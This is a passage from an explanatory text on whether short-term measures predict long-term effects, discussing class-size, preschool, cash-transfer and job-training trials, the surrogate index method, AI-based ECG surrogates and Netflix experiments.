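The experiment also did not settle whether the forecast was right for class size, the one feature of a classroom that a school board can easily change. Small classes raised scores by 4.8 percentiles, which at about $77 per percentile implies an extra $368 a year in earnings. The tax records showed no significant difference in earnings between small and large classes, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a gain of that size. Children from small classes were 1.8 percentage points more likely to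 be in college at 20, when 26.4% of the whole sample was in college.

### Pre-kindergarten in Tennessee

Tennessee later expanded a free pre-kindergarten programme for four-year-olds from low-income families. In 2009 and 2010, 79 sites had more applicants than places and offered the places at random. Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of a Statewide Prekindergarten Program on Children’s Achievement and Behavior*, followed the applicants through state school records to sixth grade, when they were 11 or 12. Among the control children whose parents the team interviewed, 63% stayed in home-based care at age four, and most of the rest went to other preschools or childcare centres.

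At the end of the pre-kindergarten year, researchers tested some of the 1,076 children whose parents had agreed to closer study. Children in the programme were ahead of the control group, especially in literacy, and the gains were largest for those who had started with low scores or whose first language was not English. Most of the advantage had disappeared by the end of kindergarten. By third grade the programme's children were behind the control group in mathematics and science, and by sixth grade they were further behind in those subjects and also behind in reading.

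Their school records were also worse. In sixth grade, 11.7% of the programme's children had a special education plan, compared with 8.4% of the others, and they had broken school rules more often since kindergarten. Their attendance was slightly lower, at 97.1% compared with 97.5%, and about the same share of each group had repeated a grade. Part of the special education gap may exist because staff had an extra year to identify problems in the programme's children, and children tend to keep a plan once they have one. The gaps in special education and serious offences, but not those in test scores, also shrank and lost statistical significance when the team estimated the missing records.

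The children in the closer study had much the same sixth-grade results as the full sample, so the early gain and the later loss happened in the same group of children. This matters because only 24.4% of families agreed to closer study in the first year, and the children who showed the early gains could have been an unusual group. Children with better early skills generally do better later, so if sixth-grade achievement is the outcome of interest, this is a case of the surrogate paradox.

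Comparing early results across states would not have revealed the problem. The programme met nine of the ten quality standards that a national institute then recommended, and its gains at the end of pre-kindergarten compared well with those in more than a dozen other states. An official looking for a model to copy might well have chosen it. Nobody knows whether the other states' programmes turned out any better, because Tennessee's is the only statewide programme that researchers have followed for so long in a randomised trial.

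Sixth-grade results may not predict adult outcomes either. A lottery study of Boston's public preschools found that children who won a place did no better on elementary school tests but later went further in education. Tennessee's children might also do better later, but they would have to improve more, because they were behind their control group while Boston's had scored about the same as theirs. Vanderbilt University, where the Tennessee researchers work, describes a further phase of the study that follows the children through high school.

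### Cash for mothers and visits from nurses

The early measure in the two trials so far was a test of skills. In Baby's First Years it was brain activity, which is much further from anything that parents or teachers would notice. To find out whether reducing poverty changes how children develop, researchers recruited low-income mothers shortly after they gave birth and gave 40% of them $333 a month and the others $20. After the first year of payments, early results suggested that infants in the $333 group had more high-frequency brain activity, according to Baby's First Years' *Phase 2 Research Strategy* (2022).

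Earlier studies had found that individual children with this pattern tended to have better thinking skills later in childhood, but no trial had shown that an intervention which raises high-frequency activity in infants also improves their language or reasoning. Some readers still treated the result as evidence of better development. A charity's summary was headlined *Unconditional monthly cash benefits for new mothers linked to improved child development*, though the finding concerned electrical signals measured at the scalp.

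The pandemic then interrupted in-person testing, so the team moved the next direct assessments to age four and extended the payments by a year. *The Effect of a Monthly Unconditional Cash Transfer on Children's Development* (Noble, Magnuson and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 891 children, with no statistically significant effect on language, executive function (skills such as planning and self-control), social and emotional problems, or high-frequency brain activity. Three secondary measures, including pre-literacy, showed no significant effect either.

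So the difference in the proxy itself was no longer detectable at age four. It may have been real and then faded, or it may have been a chance finding, and the age-four results can't show which. Either explanation is a problem for anyone who would have acted on the first-year result.

The money did change how parents behaved. Duke Center for Child and Family Policy's *Regular, Monthly Unconditional Cash Gift Increases Families’ Time and Money on Children* (2025) reports that mothers with the larger payments spent more on things for the child, and more time on early learning activities, over the first four years. That is a proximal outcome with an obvious path to the distal one, and a programme that tracked only parents' time and spending would have recorded success throughout. The link from there to the child's skills is the one that failed to appear, at least by age four. (Cash may still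 be worth giving, since families have many other uses for it.)

The Family Nurse Partnership sends specially trained nurses to visit young first-time mothers from pregnancy until the child is two. Three trials in the United States had reported benefits for children and, in some respects, for mothers. The English trial had four primary outcomes: smoking late in pregnancy, birthweight, a second pregnancy within two years, and emergency visits or unplanned hospital admissions in the child's first two years. It found no evidence of an effect on any of them (Harron, 2025, *Effects of the Family Nurse Partnership on all eligible mothers*). Among the secondary outcomes, mothers in the programme reported better language and cognitive development in their children.

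Researchers later followed the families through health, social care and school records until the children were seven. The programme did not reduce maltreatment or improve outcomes for the mothers, but children in the programme were somewhat readier for school, and more of them reached the expected standard in reading at the end of their first stage of schooling. The odds ratio for reaching the reading standard was 1.26, with a range of 1.02 to 1.57. If 60% of children reach the standard without the programme, that ratio implies that about 65% reach it with the programme.

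This finding is fragile because it depends on adjusting for the children's month of birth, the bottom of the range is barely above no effect, and a study that checks many outcomes will find a few differences by chance. It does fit with what the mothers had reported years earlier. If it is real, the trial resembles the interferon gamma trial, where the treatment helped in a way that the obvious early measure did not capture. Birthweight and hospital visits matter in themselves, but they are not good predictors of whether a child will learn to read.

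### How much of an early gain lasts

Like CAST, these four trials are limited evidence of what usually happens. In *Fadeout and Persistence of Intervention Impacts on Social-Emotional and Cognitive Skills* (2024), Emma Hart, Drew Bailey and others pooled 86 randomised trials of educational programmes for children and adolescents. About 45% of the initial effect remained six to twelve months after the programmes ended, and about 18% remained after one to two years. In the first year, effects on social-emotional skills, such as managing one's behaviour, faded at a similar rate to effects on cognitive skills. Larger initial effects faded more.

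A short-term proxy can still be useful when effects fade. If every programme lost 80% of its effect, the ranking of programmes would stay the same, and the early measure would still identify the best one. The early measure can pick the wrong programme when some programmes lose a larger share of their effect than others.

Hart, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Childhood Interventions and Life Course Development*, found 29 American programmes with both early and adult results. They ranged from nurse visits in pregnancy to drug prevention in middle school, and the adult measurement came an average of about 14 years after the first. The average effect was 0.14 SD when the programmes ended, 0.06 SD after one to two years and 0.04 SD in adulthood. An adult effect of about that size could justify a cheap programme, since 0.05 SD in this sample corresponds to about three percentage points more college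 enrolment.

They then tested the trial-level association by fitting a line through the 29 programmes:

adult effect = 0.03 + 0.13 × early effect

The predicted adult effect is 0.03 SD for a programme with no early effect and only about 0.08 SD for one with a large early effect of 0.4 SD. The slope, which is the change in predicted adult effect per 1 SD of early effect, is uncertain (p = 0.30) and depends heavily on single programmes. It falls to 0.04 without Perry Preschool, a small 1960s experiment with the largest early and adult effects in the sample, and rises to 0.21 without Higher Achievement, an after-school programme.

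Later follow-ups predicted effects in adulthood better. Across the 13 programmes with suitable data, the slope was 0.94 for effects measured one to two years after the programme ended, so differences between programmes at that point carried over to adulthood almost one for one. When Hart and colleagues used only outcomes that studies had measured in the same way at each stage, the slope was 0.71, but this left only eight programmes. For follow-ups at six to twelve months, results ranged from no association to a slope of 0.27.

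STAR is evidence against waiting, since its first test forecast earnings well and its later tests forecast them badly. However, the evidence for waiting comes from averages of many kinds of outcome in a few programmes, whereas the later STAR forecasts used test scores alone. STAR's classrooms also taught similar lessons to children of the same age and used the same test, so they are a plausible *intervention class*, a set of interventions similar enough that what researchers learn about a proxy from some can be applied to the others. Nurse visits and drug prevention lessons are too different to form such a class. Researchers established blood pressure as a surrogate one drug class at a time, but there are too few long trials of children's programmes to do the same for each type of programme.

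### Test scores and graduation

School choice programmes, such as charter schools and vouchers, give families an alternative to the school that their district assigns. In *Do Impacts on Test Scores Even Matter?*, Hitt, McShane and Wolf (2018) reviewed studies that had estimated a programme's effects on both test scores and later attainment. Giving Compass reports that 34 studies covered test scores and high school graduation. The researchers concluded that a programme's effect on scores only weakly predicted its effect on graduation or college attendance. If so, an official who closes the schools with the smallest score gains may be closing some that do most to keep pupils in education.

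Michael Petrilli, president of the Thomas B. Fordham Institute, an education think tank, replied in a series of articles. In Education Next's *A Closer Look at “Mismatch” in School Choice Studies*, he objected that the review included selective high schools, vocational programmes and high schools that offer early college courses. He thought these were only incidentally about choice, or were designed in ways that would lead anyone to expect test scores and attainment to diverge. In Education Next's *Are There Schools of Choice That Hurt Test Scores*, he argued that the overwhelming majority of studies of the remaining programmes found gains on both. In his final article, Education Next's *School Choice, Test Scores and Long-Term Outcomes*, he called the evidence ambiguous and asked both sides to be more cautious.

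Patrick Wolf, who co-wrote the review, replied in Education Next's *A Flawed Critique of Our School Choice Achievement-Attainment Divide Study* that Petrilli had searched for a specification that gave the result he wanted and had generalised from outliers. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, added that Petrilli's exclusions removed more than a third of the studies on graduation.

Petrilli's exclusions in effect claim that test scores are a good proxy only for some classes of intervention, which is reasonable. A vocational school may keep pupils enrolled because the courses interest them, without teaching them more algebra. But an analyst who decides which programmes belong in a class after seeing the results can make almost any proxy look good. His other point, that most programmes improve both scores and graduation, does not show that scores can be used to choose between programmes.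 Suppose one programme raises scores by 8 points and graduation by 1 point, and another raises scores by 1 and graduation by 8. Someone choosing by scores would pick the first, although the second does more for graduation.

Error in each study's estimates also weakens the review's conclusion, because it makes a correlation across studies look weaker than it is. The dispute therefore leaves open how strongly effects on scores and graduation are related among similar schools. It does not establish the close trial-level association that the FDA's advisers saw for blood pressure.

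Research on teachers is more informative, because a school system has thousands of them and researchers can treat each one as a separate intervention. In *What Do Test Scores Miss?*, Jackson (2018) estimated how much individual ninth-grade teachers changed their pupils' test scores and how much they changed an index of behaviour (absences, suspensions, course grades and whether the pupil repeated the year). The two effects were only weakly correlated, so many teachers who improved one did little for the other. Teachers who improved behaviour tended to raise high school completion more than teachers who improved test scores. In a 2016 working paper of the same title, Jackson calculated that using both measures instead of scores alone more than doubled the share of teachers' longer-run effects that could be predicted.

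The National Council on Teacher Quality, an American research and policy group, objected that course grades partly measure academic skill. According to NCTQ, the behaviour index no longer predicted the later outcomes to a statistically significant degree once Jackson removed grades. Jackson replied that grades only needed to carry some information that test scores do not. If they do, test scores are an incomplete proxy, but relying on grades weakens the case that behaviour is what matters. Pupils need passing grades to graduate, so including grades would help the index predict graduation even if behaviour had no effect.

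*The Effects of Teacher Quality*, a later study, used a different outcome and is less open to this objection. It links school records in North Carolina to arrest and court records. Teachers' effects on test scores were correlated with their effects on college attendance but not with their effects on later arrests. Teachers who reduced suspensions and improved attendance also reduced later arrests. A district that wants more graduates and fewer arrests would therefore need at least two early measures, and would have to decide how to weight them. The *surrogate index*, a formal method that economists have tested on job training, combines several early measures into one forecast.

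### Why gains fade and sometimes return

The simplest explanation of fade-out is that the control group catches up. If a programme teaches four-year-olds the alphabet, the other children learn it in kindergarten a year later, and the difference between the groups disappears even though the first group has lost nothing. *On the mechanisms of fadeout*, a meta-analysis of 42 studies of preschool and school programmes, found support for explanations of this type and no robust evidence against them.

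Catch-up probably doesn't fully explain why gains fade. If it did, gains might last longer in skills with no natural ceiling, such as vocabulary, than in skills that nearly every child soon masters, such as naming letters. *Using Meta-Analytic Data to Examine Fadeout and Persistence of Intervention Impacts* (Rosengarten, Hart and colleagues, 2024) found no such pattern six to twelve months after programmes ended. In some of its models, gains in skills with a ceiling persisted slightly better. Catch-up also cannot explain the Tennessee results, because it can erase a lead but cannot turn it into a deficit.

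A second explanation is that programmes build lasting skills that the tests do not measure. The best evidence comes from STAR, where teachers rated some pupils in fourth and eighth grade on effort, initiative and disruptive behaviour. Pupils from better kindergarten classrooms had higher ratings in both grades, although their test scores were no longer significantly higher. Higher fourth-grade ratings were associated with higher adult earnings but had little relationship with later test scores, which could explain why an effect fades from test scores but later appears in earnings.

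However, the improvement in fourth-grade ratings implies a gain of only about $139 a year, more than the $40 implied by that year's test scores but well short of the actual $483. Teachers had also rated fewer than a third of the pupils. The 2024 meta-analysis found that gains in social-emotional skills fade too. In the 29 programmes with adult follow-up, early effects on social-emotional skills predicted adult effects no better than early effects on cognitive skills did, and the estimates leaned towards cognitive skills as the better predictor. Early social-emotional effects did look more useful for predicting later drug and alcohol use, which many of the programmes had set out to prevent.

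Missing skills could also explain harm. In Chalkbeat's *Students who were part of Tennessee pre-K program continue to trail peers*, Dale Farran, one of the Tennessee researchers, said that such programmes concentrate on letters and numbers, group instruction and strict control of behaviour, at the expense of play and exploration. Such teaching might raise early literacy scores while weakening children's interest in school, much as the invented tutor in the first section raised practice scores while pupils got used to waiting for help. The trial can't confirm this because it compared children who had the programme with children who didn't, rather than comparing two styles of teaching.

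Others blame the schools that children attend next. If a kindergarten teacher spends the autumn on letters that some pupils already know, those pupils gain nothing from their head start. In Tennessee, the programme did raise third-grade scores among the 12% of children who went on to better schools and had better teachers. But this small subgroup may differ in other ways, and it is also plausible that the advantage would shrink faster in good schools, because control children would catch up fastest there. If later schooling does determine whether a gain lasts, the same rise in early scores could matter a lot in one district and not at all in another, and no early test could show which.

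Hart and Bailey favour a more diffuse explanation, in which a programme slightly changes many connected things, including skills, relationships and opportunities. They suggest that the effect on any single skill fades, but small effects on the others continue to influence each other, and the overall effect remaining by the second year roughly persists into adulthood. This explanation matches the averages in their data, but they did not set out to test it, and individual trials vary widely around those averages.

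Sometimes a gain needs to last only until a particular decision. KIPP, a network of charter schools, tries to raise middle-school pupils' achievement in time for them to enter a strong high school. A pupil who gets in may benefit from that school for years, even if the gain in test scores soon disappears. The same gain in second grade might fade before it could help the pupil get into a better school.

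## Forecasting nine-year employment from the first six quarters

The *surrogate index* combines several early measures into one forecast of a long-term outcome, with weights that come from data on people whose later outcomes are already known. Evaluators then use the forecast in place of the outcome itself. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out the method and tried it on a job-training experiment whose long-term results they already had. (The earnings forecasts for Project STAR were a simple version, with one test as the only early measure.)

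The experiment was a trial of Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN), a California programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside County, staff encouraged people to take any job they could get, while other counties emphasised training more. The trial randomly assigned 4,405 people in Riverside to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, and state insurance records show who had work in each of the next 36 quarters. Over those nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 1.2 points.

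### Three steps to a forecast

Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's late results and tried to predict them from the early ones. They took records for 13,725 people from the trial's sites in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring who had been in the programme there. They used these records to fit an equation that predicts a person's employment over nine years from background characteristics and the first few quarters of employment, earnings and welfare receipt. They then applied the equation to both groups in Riverside and subtracted the control group's average forecast from the programme group's.

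With S for the early measures, X for background characteristics and Y for the late outcome, the index is

index(S, X) = average Y among people in the older records with the same S and X

and the estimated long-term effect is

effect = average index in the treated group − average index in the control group

If the index is a weighted sum of the early measures, and the two groups have similar backgrounds, this reduces to

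effect = b₁ × (effect on measure 1) + b₂ × (effect on measure 2) + …

where each b is the weight of that measure in the older records.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a district is testing an AI maths tutor on 11-year-olds and wants to know what it will do to their exam marks at 16. The district has records of older pupils from age 11 to 16, and in these the best prediction is

exam mark = 20 + 0.5 × test score at 11 + 0.2 × attendance (%)

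| Group in the new trial | Test score at 11 | Attendance | Forecast exam mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor | 64 | 95% | 20 + 32 + 19 = 71.0 |
| Control | 58 | 93% | 20 + 29 + 18.6 = 67.6 |
| Difference | 6 | 2 points | 3.4 |

The weights give the same answer directly: 0.5 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.4 marks.

In Riverside, the forecast depended on how many quarters of early data it used. The table compares it with a forecast that assumes the average effect so far will last.

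| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index forecast (points) | Standard error of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 0.6 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 | 0.7 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 | 0.9 |
| Actual nine-year effect | | 6.4 | 1.2 |

After six quarters, the index was within 0.3 percentage points of the nine-year result. The programme's benefit was shrinking, so the average effect measured up to then was almost twice as large as the nine-year result. That average took more than 25 quarters to come within two standard errors of the nine-year result. The index was more accurate because people in the other counties had often lost or left their early jobs, so the equation predicted that only part of an early gain in employment would last. The index also forecast an earnings gain of $239 a quarter, close to the actual $249.

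The forecast was also more precise than the nine-year measurement. Athey and colleagues report a 35% reduction in the standard error, but their detailed results for employment imply a larger one, from 1.2 points to 0.6. Illnesses, layoffs and house moves unrelated to the programme affect a person's work record over nine years, and the forecast leaves out most of that variation.

Riverside was a favourable test in some respects. The older records came from the same state, the same years and the same kind of programme, and the researchers could compare the forecast at every possible cut-off with the known nine-year result. An evaluator in 1990 could not have known that six quarters would be enough. With three quarters of data, the forecast was 4.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3.4 to 5.0, which excludes the trial's eventual result of 6.4. Athey and colleagues therefore propose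 a public library of indices that records which early measures have matched long-term results for each type of programme. If the finding holds up in other trials, the library would list six quarters of data for job training.

Other researchers have used the method to study, for example, free college tuition and a technology for monitoring farming in Paraguay, as Chen and Ritzwoller (2022) note in *Semiparametric Estimation of Long-Term Treatment Effects*. Online platforms build similar indices to judge changes to their products, as *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) describes.

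### What has to be true

The method rests on three assumptions, and the invented maths tutor can break each of them.

Random assignment is the easiest condition to secure. If pupils volunteer for the tutor instead, they may be keener than other pupils and might have scored 4 points higher on the test even without it. The index would then overstate the tutor's effect by 0.5 × 4 = 2 marks. Adjusting for background characteristics can remove this bias only if the records capture whatever made the volunteers different.

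The second assumption, *surrogacy*, applies Prentice's condition to several measures at once. Among pupils with the same test score, attendance and background, those who had the tutor must have the same expected exam mark as those who didn't. The assumption fails if the tutor also affects exam marks in a way that bypasses test scores and attendance. If such an effect lowers pupils' marks at 16 by 4, the forecast is still a gain of 3.4 marks, while the real effect is a loss of 0.6.

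Surrogacy can also fail when there is no bypassing effect. Suppose that parents who help with homework raise both the test score at 11 and the exam mark at 16, but the records have no data on parents. In those records, each extra test point goes with 0.5 more exam marks, but perhaps 0.3 of that comes from the parents' help, so a point gained from the tutor adds only 0.2. The tutor raises the test score by 6 points and so adds 1.2 exam marks, but the index predicts 3. Randomly assigning the tutor does not solve this, because the test scores in the older records were not randomly assigned. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) notes that hidden common causes like this can lead to overestimates and even to the surrogate paradox.

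Using more early measures is the main defence against both problems. Athey and colleagues give the example of a clickbait advert, which gets clicks from people who have no interest in the product. If clicks predicted purchases for past adverts because those adverts were informative, an index built on clicks alone will rate the clickbait highly. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website should reduce the error, since clickbait does little to increase it. For the tutor, adding a measure of how pupils work without help might reduce the error in the same way.

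The third assumption, *comparability*, is that early and late outcomes have the same relationship in the older records as in the new trial. Some failures are harmless. If the exam has become 5 marks harder for everyone, both groups' forecasts are 5 marks too high and the difference between them is still right. But if a new syllabus halves how much the abilities tested at 11 add to exam marks, the gain forecast from test scores will be 3 marks when it should be 1.5.

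The forecast also depends on what happened to the older pupils after the test. Schools may have moved those with high scores into advanced classes, which raised their exam marks further. The equation attributes that gain to the test score, so the forecast will be too high if the tutored pupils don't get into advanced classes. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) describes this problem and proposes removing the effect of such later investments from the older data before building the index.

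*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) points out that surrogacy and comparability are both claims that one relationship stays the same, across treated and untreated people for surrogacy and across old and new data for comparability. Like Prentice's original condition, both are hard to check before the late outcomes arrive. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work* (2026) notes that bypassing effects are common in practice.

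Athey and colleagues had all nine years of data, so they could test both surrogacy and comparability. With three quarters of early measures, surrogacy failed: the programme was associated with 2.4 percentage points more employment than those measures explained. With six quarters, the unexplained part fell to 0.4 points and was no longer statistically significant. Comparability failed even with six quarters. Employment over the nine years was about 1.1 points lower among Riverside residents than among people elsewhere with the same early records and background, a statistically significant difference. The forecast of the programme's effect was still close, probably because most of this error was common to the treatment and control groups and cancelled out.

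They also calculated what the six-quarter data could establish without each assumption. Without the surrogacy assumption, the long-term effect on employment could be anywhere from −18.6 to +12.4 points. Without the comparability assumption, the range is −7.6 to +19.4. Both ranges include zero, so dropping either assumption leaves it unclear whether the programme helped or harmed. Nearly all the precision of the forecast therefore came from the assumptions.

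### A precise forecast that was wrong

A confidence interval reflects chance in who was sampled and who was assigned to each group, but not the possibility that an assumption is wrong. The index has a narrow interval because it leaves out everything about the late outcome that the early measures don't predict, including any late effect of the treatment itself.

The index gave a narrow but misleading interval for Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people. In *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, Hung and Chen (2026) used data from the programme's randomised trial to predict fourth-year earnings from earnings and employment in the second and third years. They split the participants at random into two halves, treating one as the older records and the other as the new experiment, so the two were comparable by design.

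| Effect in year four | Trial result (standard error) | Surrogate index (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly earnings | $15.30 (5.49) | $7.05 (3.70) |
| Share of weeks in work | 2.87 points (1.14) | 0.80 points (0.67) |

The index underestimated the earnings gain by more than half and the employment gain by almost three-quarters, although it used data up to the year before. Its 95% intervals were about −$0.20 to $14.30 for earnings and −0.5 to 2.1 percentage points for employment, and neither contains the trial's estimate. Both include zero, so an evaluator with only the index would have reported no statistically significant effect on either outcome.

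Hung and Chen's explanation is that trainees earn less at first because they are studying instead of working. In ordinary records, low early earnings are often a sign of lower ability or motivation, so the equation predicts low later earnings as well. But a trainee's early earnings can be low because of time spent on training that raises later earnings. Assignment to Job Corps did predict higher fourth-year earnings even among people with the same early record. Hung and Chen tried to correct for unmeasured ability by using two background facts, whether participants held a high school equivalency certificate and whether English was their first language. The corrected estimate was $16.43, close to the truth, but its standard error of $7.92 was larger than that from measuring the outcome directly.

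The contrast with Riverside fits this explanation. A programme that pushes people into any available job works through early employment, which the index measures, whereas one that keeps people in a classroom may work by delaying employment. Similarly, a tutor that makes pupils struggle with a problem before helping them could lower their practice scores now but improve their skills later.

### Nine trials with known answers

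Two job-training trials are too few to show how well the method works in general. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) repeated the exercise on nine randomised trials from poorer countries, with follow-ups of 5 to 20 years. The treatments included cash for families in Colombia and Mexico, business grants in Uganda and Sri Lanka, deworming pills in Kenya and psychotherapy for depressed pregnant women in Pakistan. For each trial, the researchers used the control group to estimate how early outcomes relate to late ones, forecast the late outcome for everyone, and compared the forecast treatment effect with the measured one.

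The real long-term effects averaged 0.105 SD, and the index underestimated them by an average of about 0.05 SD, or roughly half. As in Job Corps, its estimates were more precise but biased, with standard errors averaging 52% of those from the trials' own long-term data. It tended to underestimate larger effects by more. When the real effect was 0.1 SD larger, the forecast was typically only 0.03 SD larger, although noise in the trials' own estimates makes this relationship look weaker than it is.

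Using more early measures helped only slightly. An index built on the single best predictor fell short by 0.059 SD, and one that used every available measure fell short by 0.049 SD. Two machine-learning methods, which can pick out the useful measures or find complicated patterns among them, did no better than the full index, falling short by 0.051 and 0.057 SD. Adding background characteristics made most versions worse. Bernard and colleagues suspect that leaving out facts such as family wealth makes the early measures seem more valuable than they are, and that this happened to offset some of the shortfall. They advise against relying on such errors to cancel out.

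Waiting longer to take the last early measure did not help much. Each extra year between that measure and the final outcome was associated with an error about 0.006 to 0.009 SD larger, as expected, but the estimates were too uncertain to rule out no relationship. Errors were also larger for complex treatments, such as a training programme with several parts, than for simple ones, such as a cash grant (0.107 compared with 0.059 SD). This difference could be due to chance, because the comparison included only 16 treatments.

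Forecasts of treatment effects were not detectably better where the model predicted individuals' outcomes more accurately, even though the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes in the control groups ranged from 0.02 to 0.92. A model can predict a child's adult income very well from the parents' income, but that doesn't help it forecast the effect of a deworming pill, which does not change the parents' income.

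The most likely reason for the shortfall is that the surveys missed some of the ways the treatments worked. Deworming might raise adult income partly through schooling, which the researchers recorded, and partly through social skills, which they did not. If both effects are positive, a forecast that counts only schooling will be too low. Bernard and colleagues also blame the equations for pulling predictions towards the average. But any forecast from incomplete information varies less than the real outcomes, and this alone would not bias the comparison between groups if the early measures captured the whole effect.

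They suggest treating an index forecast as a reasonable lower bound on the long-term benefit, but that is risky for a single decision. The errors had a standard deviation of about 0.09 SD around their average, so if they follow a bell curve, about three forecasts in ten would be too high. These trials were probably also a favourable sample, because researchers tend to do ten-year follow-ups of programmes that looked promising after two years. Most of the treatments helped, so the finding that forecasts were too low on average is weak evidence about a treatment with a hidden harm, where the part of the effect that the forecast misses is negative.

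The Pakistani trial also shows the danger of using an early effect without any forecast. One year after the therapy, depression was 39 percentage points less common among the women who had received it, but after seven years the difference was 5 points. Other benefits lasted: the women had more control over money and invested more time and money in their children, by 0.2 to 0.3 SD. A developer who tracked only depression at one year would have greatly overestimated the lasting effect on depression and missed the effects on parenting.

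### When a machine-learning model makes the forecast

The forecasting equation can be a neural network instead of a simple regression on a few survey answers. Neural networks can predict outcomes from heart recordings, scans or, in principle, the full transcript of a tutoring session. Such data might reflect effects that no one thought to measure, which would make surrogacy more plausible. But the network learns whatever predicts the outcome in its training data, which may not be what the treatment changes.

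Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*, study a version that needs no control group. They train a model on untreated patients to predict an outcome such as heart failure from an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity. For each treated patient, they use one ECG from before the treatment and one from after it. If the ECGs are two years apart, the model predicts the risk seven years after the first and five years after the second, so both predictions refer to the same date. The estimated treatment effect is the average difference between the two predictions.

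A simulation in the paper shows that two equally accurate models can differ in their value as surrogates. Two hidden health factors influence the outcome equally, and the treatment changes only the first. One model measures the second factor precisely and the first imprecisely, and the other does the reverse. Both explain 51% of the variation in outcomes among untreated patients, so an ordinary accuracy test would not show which is the better surrogate. The simulation's settings imply a true treatment effect of about 0.66. The model that measures the first factor imprecisely underestimates this effect by 0.53, and the other underestimates it by only 0.01.

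Dean and colleagues found a milder version of this in hospital data. Two types of breast cancer drug, anthracyclines and trastuzumab, can both cause heart failure, apparently in different ways. Anthracyclines do lasting structural damage, while trastuzumab blocks a signalling pathway and its effect seems reversible. The team trained a model on ECGs from patients who had taken neither drug. It was fairly accurate, giving a patient who later developed heart failure a higher risk score than one who did not about 85% of the time. The team also ran the checks that were possible without late outcomes, such as whether the cancer patients' ECGs resembled those in the training data, and found no serious problem.

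The model's forecasts still recovered the harm from anthracyclines better than the harm from trastuzumab. Part of the gap may be chance, since only 195 patients had taken trastuzumab, and the benchmark was a statistical comparison with other cancer patients rather than a randomised trial. But we would expect a gap if an ECG shows structural damage more clearly than a blocked pathway. As with blood pressure, evidence from one class of drug may not apply to another.

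The risk is lower when the AI only automates a measurement. For example, the FDA has accepted an AI tool for scoring liver biopsies in drug trials, a task that a pathologist would otherwise do by eye. Researchers can use the usual methods to study separately whether the biopsy score predicts how patients fare.

For forecasts, Dean and colleagues recommend a correction that uses real late outcomes from some of the people:

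corrected effect = forecast effect + (actual − forecast, treated people) − (actual − forecast, untreated people)

where each bracket is an average. In the maths tutor example, the forecast gain was 3.4 marks. Suppose the district later collects exam marks for 200 pupils from each group and finds that tutored pupils scored 2 marks below their forecasts and the others 0.5 below. The corrected gain is 3.4 − 2 + 0.5 = 1.9 marks.

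In the simulation, real outcomes for 250 of the 5,000 treated patients were enough to remove nearly all of the poor model's bias. The corrected estimate's confidence interval was also 29% narrower than one based on those 250 outcomes alone, so even a poor forecast added some information. With a nearly perfect model, the interval was 89% narrower.

The correction requires outcome data for treated people. Hospitals had this data for both cancer drugs because doctors had prescribed them for decades. A company that has just released an AI tutor has none, so it will have to follow at least a sample of its pupils until they sit the exam.

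## Online platforms that ran short experiments for longer

An online platform can follow users for months at little cost, because its software already records every visit. Platforms also run far more randomised trials than hospitals or schools. A platform with more than ten million monthly users typically runs 10,000 to 100,000 or more a year, each comparing the current product with a changed version for three days to three months. These figures come from *Evaluating for the long term*, the August 2026 report of a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities.

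The workshop's standard problem was a change to a ranking algorithm, which decides what each user sees first. After seven days the platform has data on clicks, comments and return visits, and it wants to know how the change will affect the number of daily users six months later. Most of the experts thought effects rarely change sign over time, and published work overstates the danger because reversals are more interesting. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they could not find an experiment in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. But the experts agreed that few companies have published systematic evidence.

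### Two weeks and two months at Netflix

Netflix is an exception. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used 200 tests of its recommendation algorithms, with 1,098 test arms, to check whether decisions made after 14 days would have matched decisions made after 63. The long-term outcome was a measure's daily average over the 63 days. The early decisions used a surrogate index built only from the first 14 days of the same measure. A change qualified for launch if its estimated effect was positive and statistically significant.

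The two decisions matched about 95% of the time, largely because most changes have no detectable effect and would not be launched at either point. The two-week rule would have launched 65% of the changes that qualified at two months. Of all the changes it would have launched, 79% qualified at two months. These three percentages imply roughly the following split for every 1,000 changes.

| | Launch at two months | No launch at two months |
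|---|---|---|
| Launch at two weeks | 62 | 17 |
| No launch at two weeks | 34 | 887 |

Never launching anything would have matched the two-month decision about 90% of the time, so the better evidence for the early reading is that no change that looked good early on was significantly harmful at two months. Noise in the two-month results also explains some of the mismatches.

Zhang and colleagues argue that shorter tests are worthwhile even though they miss some improvements. A company that finds 65% as many improvements per test needs about 53% more tests to find the same number, and shortening tests from two months to two weeks lets it run up to four times as many. This argument depends on the company having many inexpensive ideas to test.

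### Why an early reading of the target is hard to beat

Netflix's early measure was the same metric as its long-term target, measured earlier. The workshop's experts broadly agreed that more elaborate forecasts often do no better than this. One reason is that the first 14 days make up 22% of the 63 days in Netflix's average, so part of the long-term result is already known by then.

An early measurement of the target outcome also includes every effect that has appeared so far, however it came about. Suppose a new ranking helps people find films faster but also bores them with similar titles. Early viewing time reflects both effects, whereas a forecast based on clicks needs a correct estimate of how much viewing each click leads to. The main uncertainty with early viewing time is whether the effect will last. It often does because, unlike a preschool programme that ends, a new ranking stays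 in place after the test.

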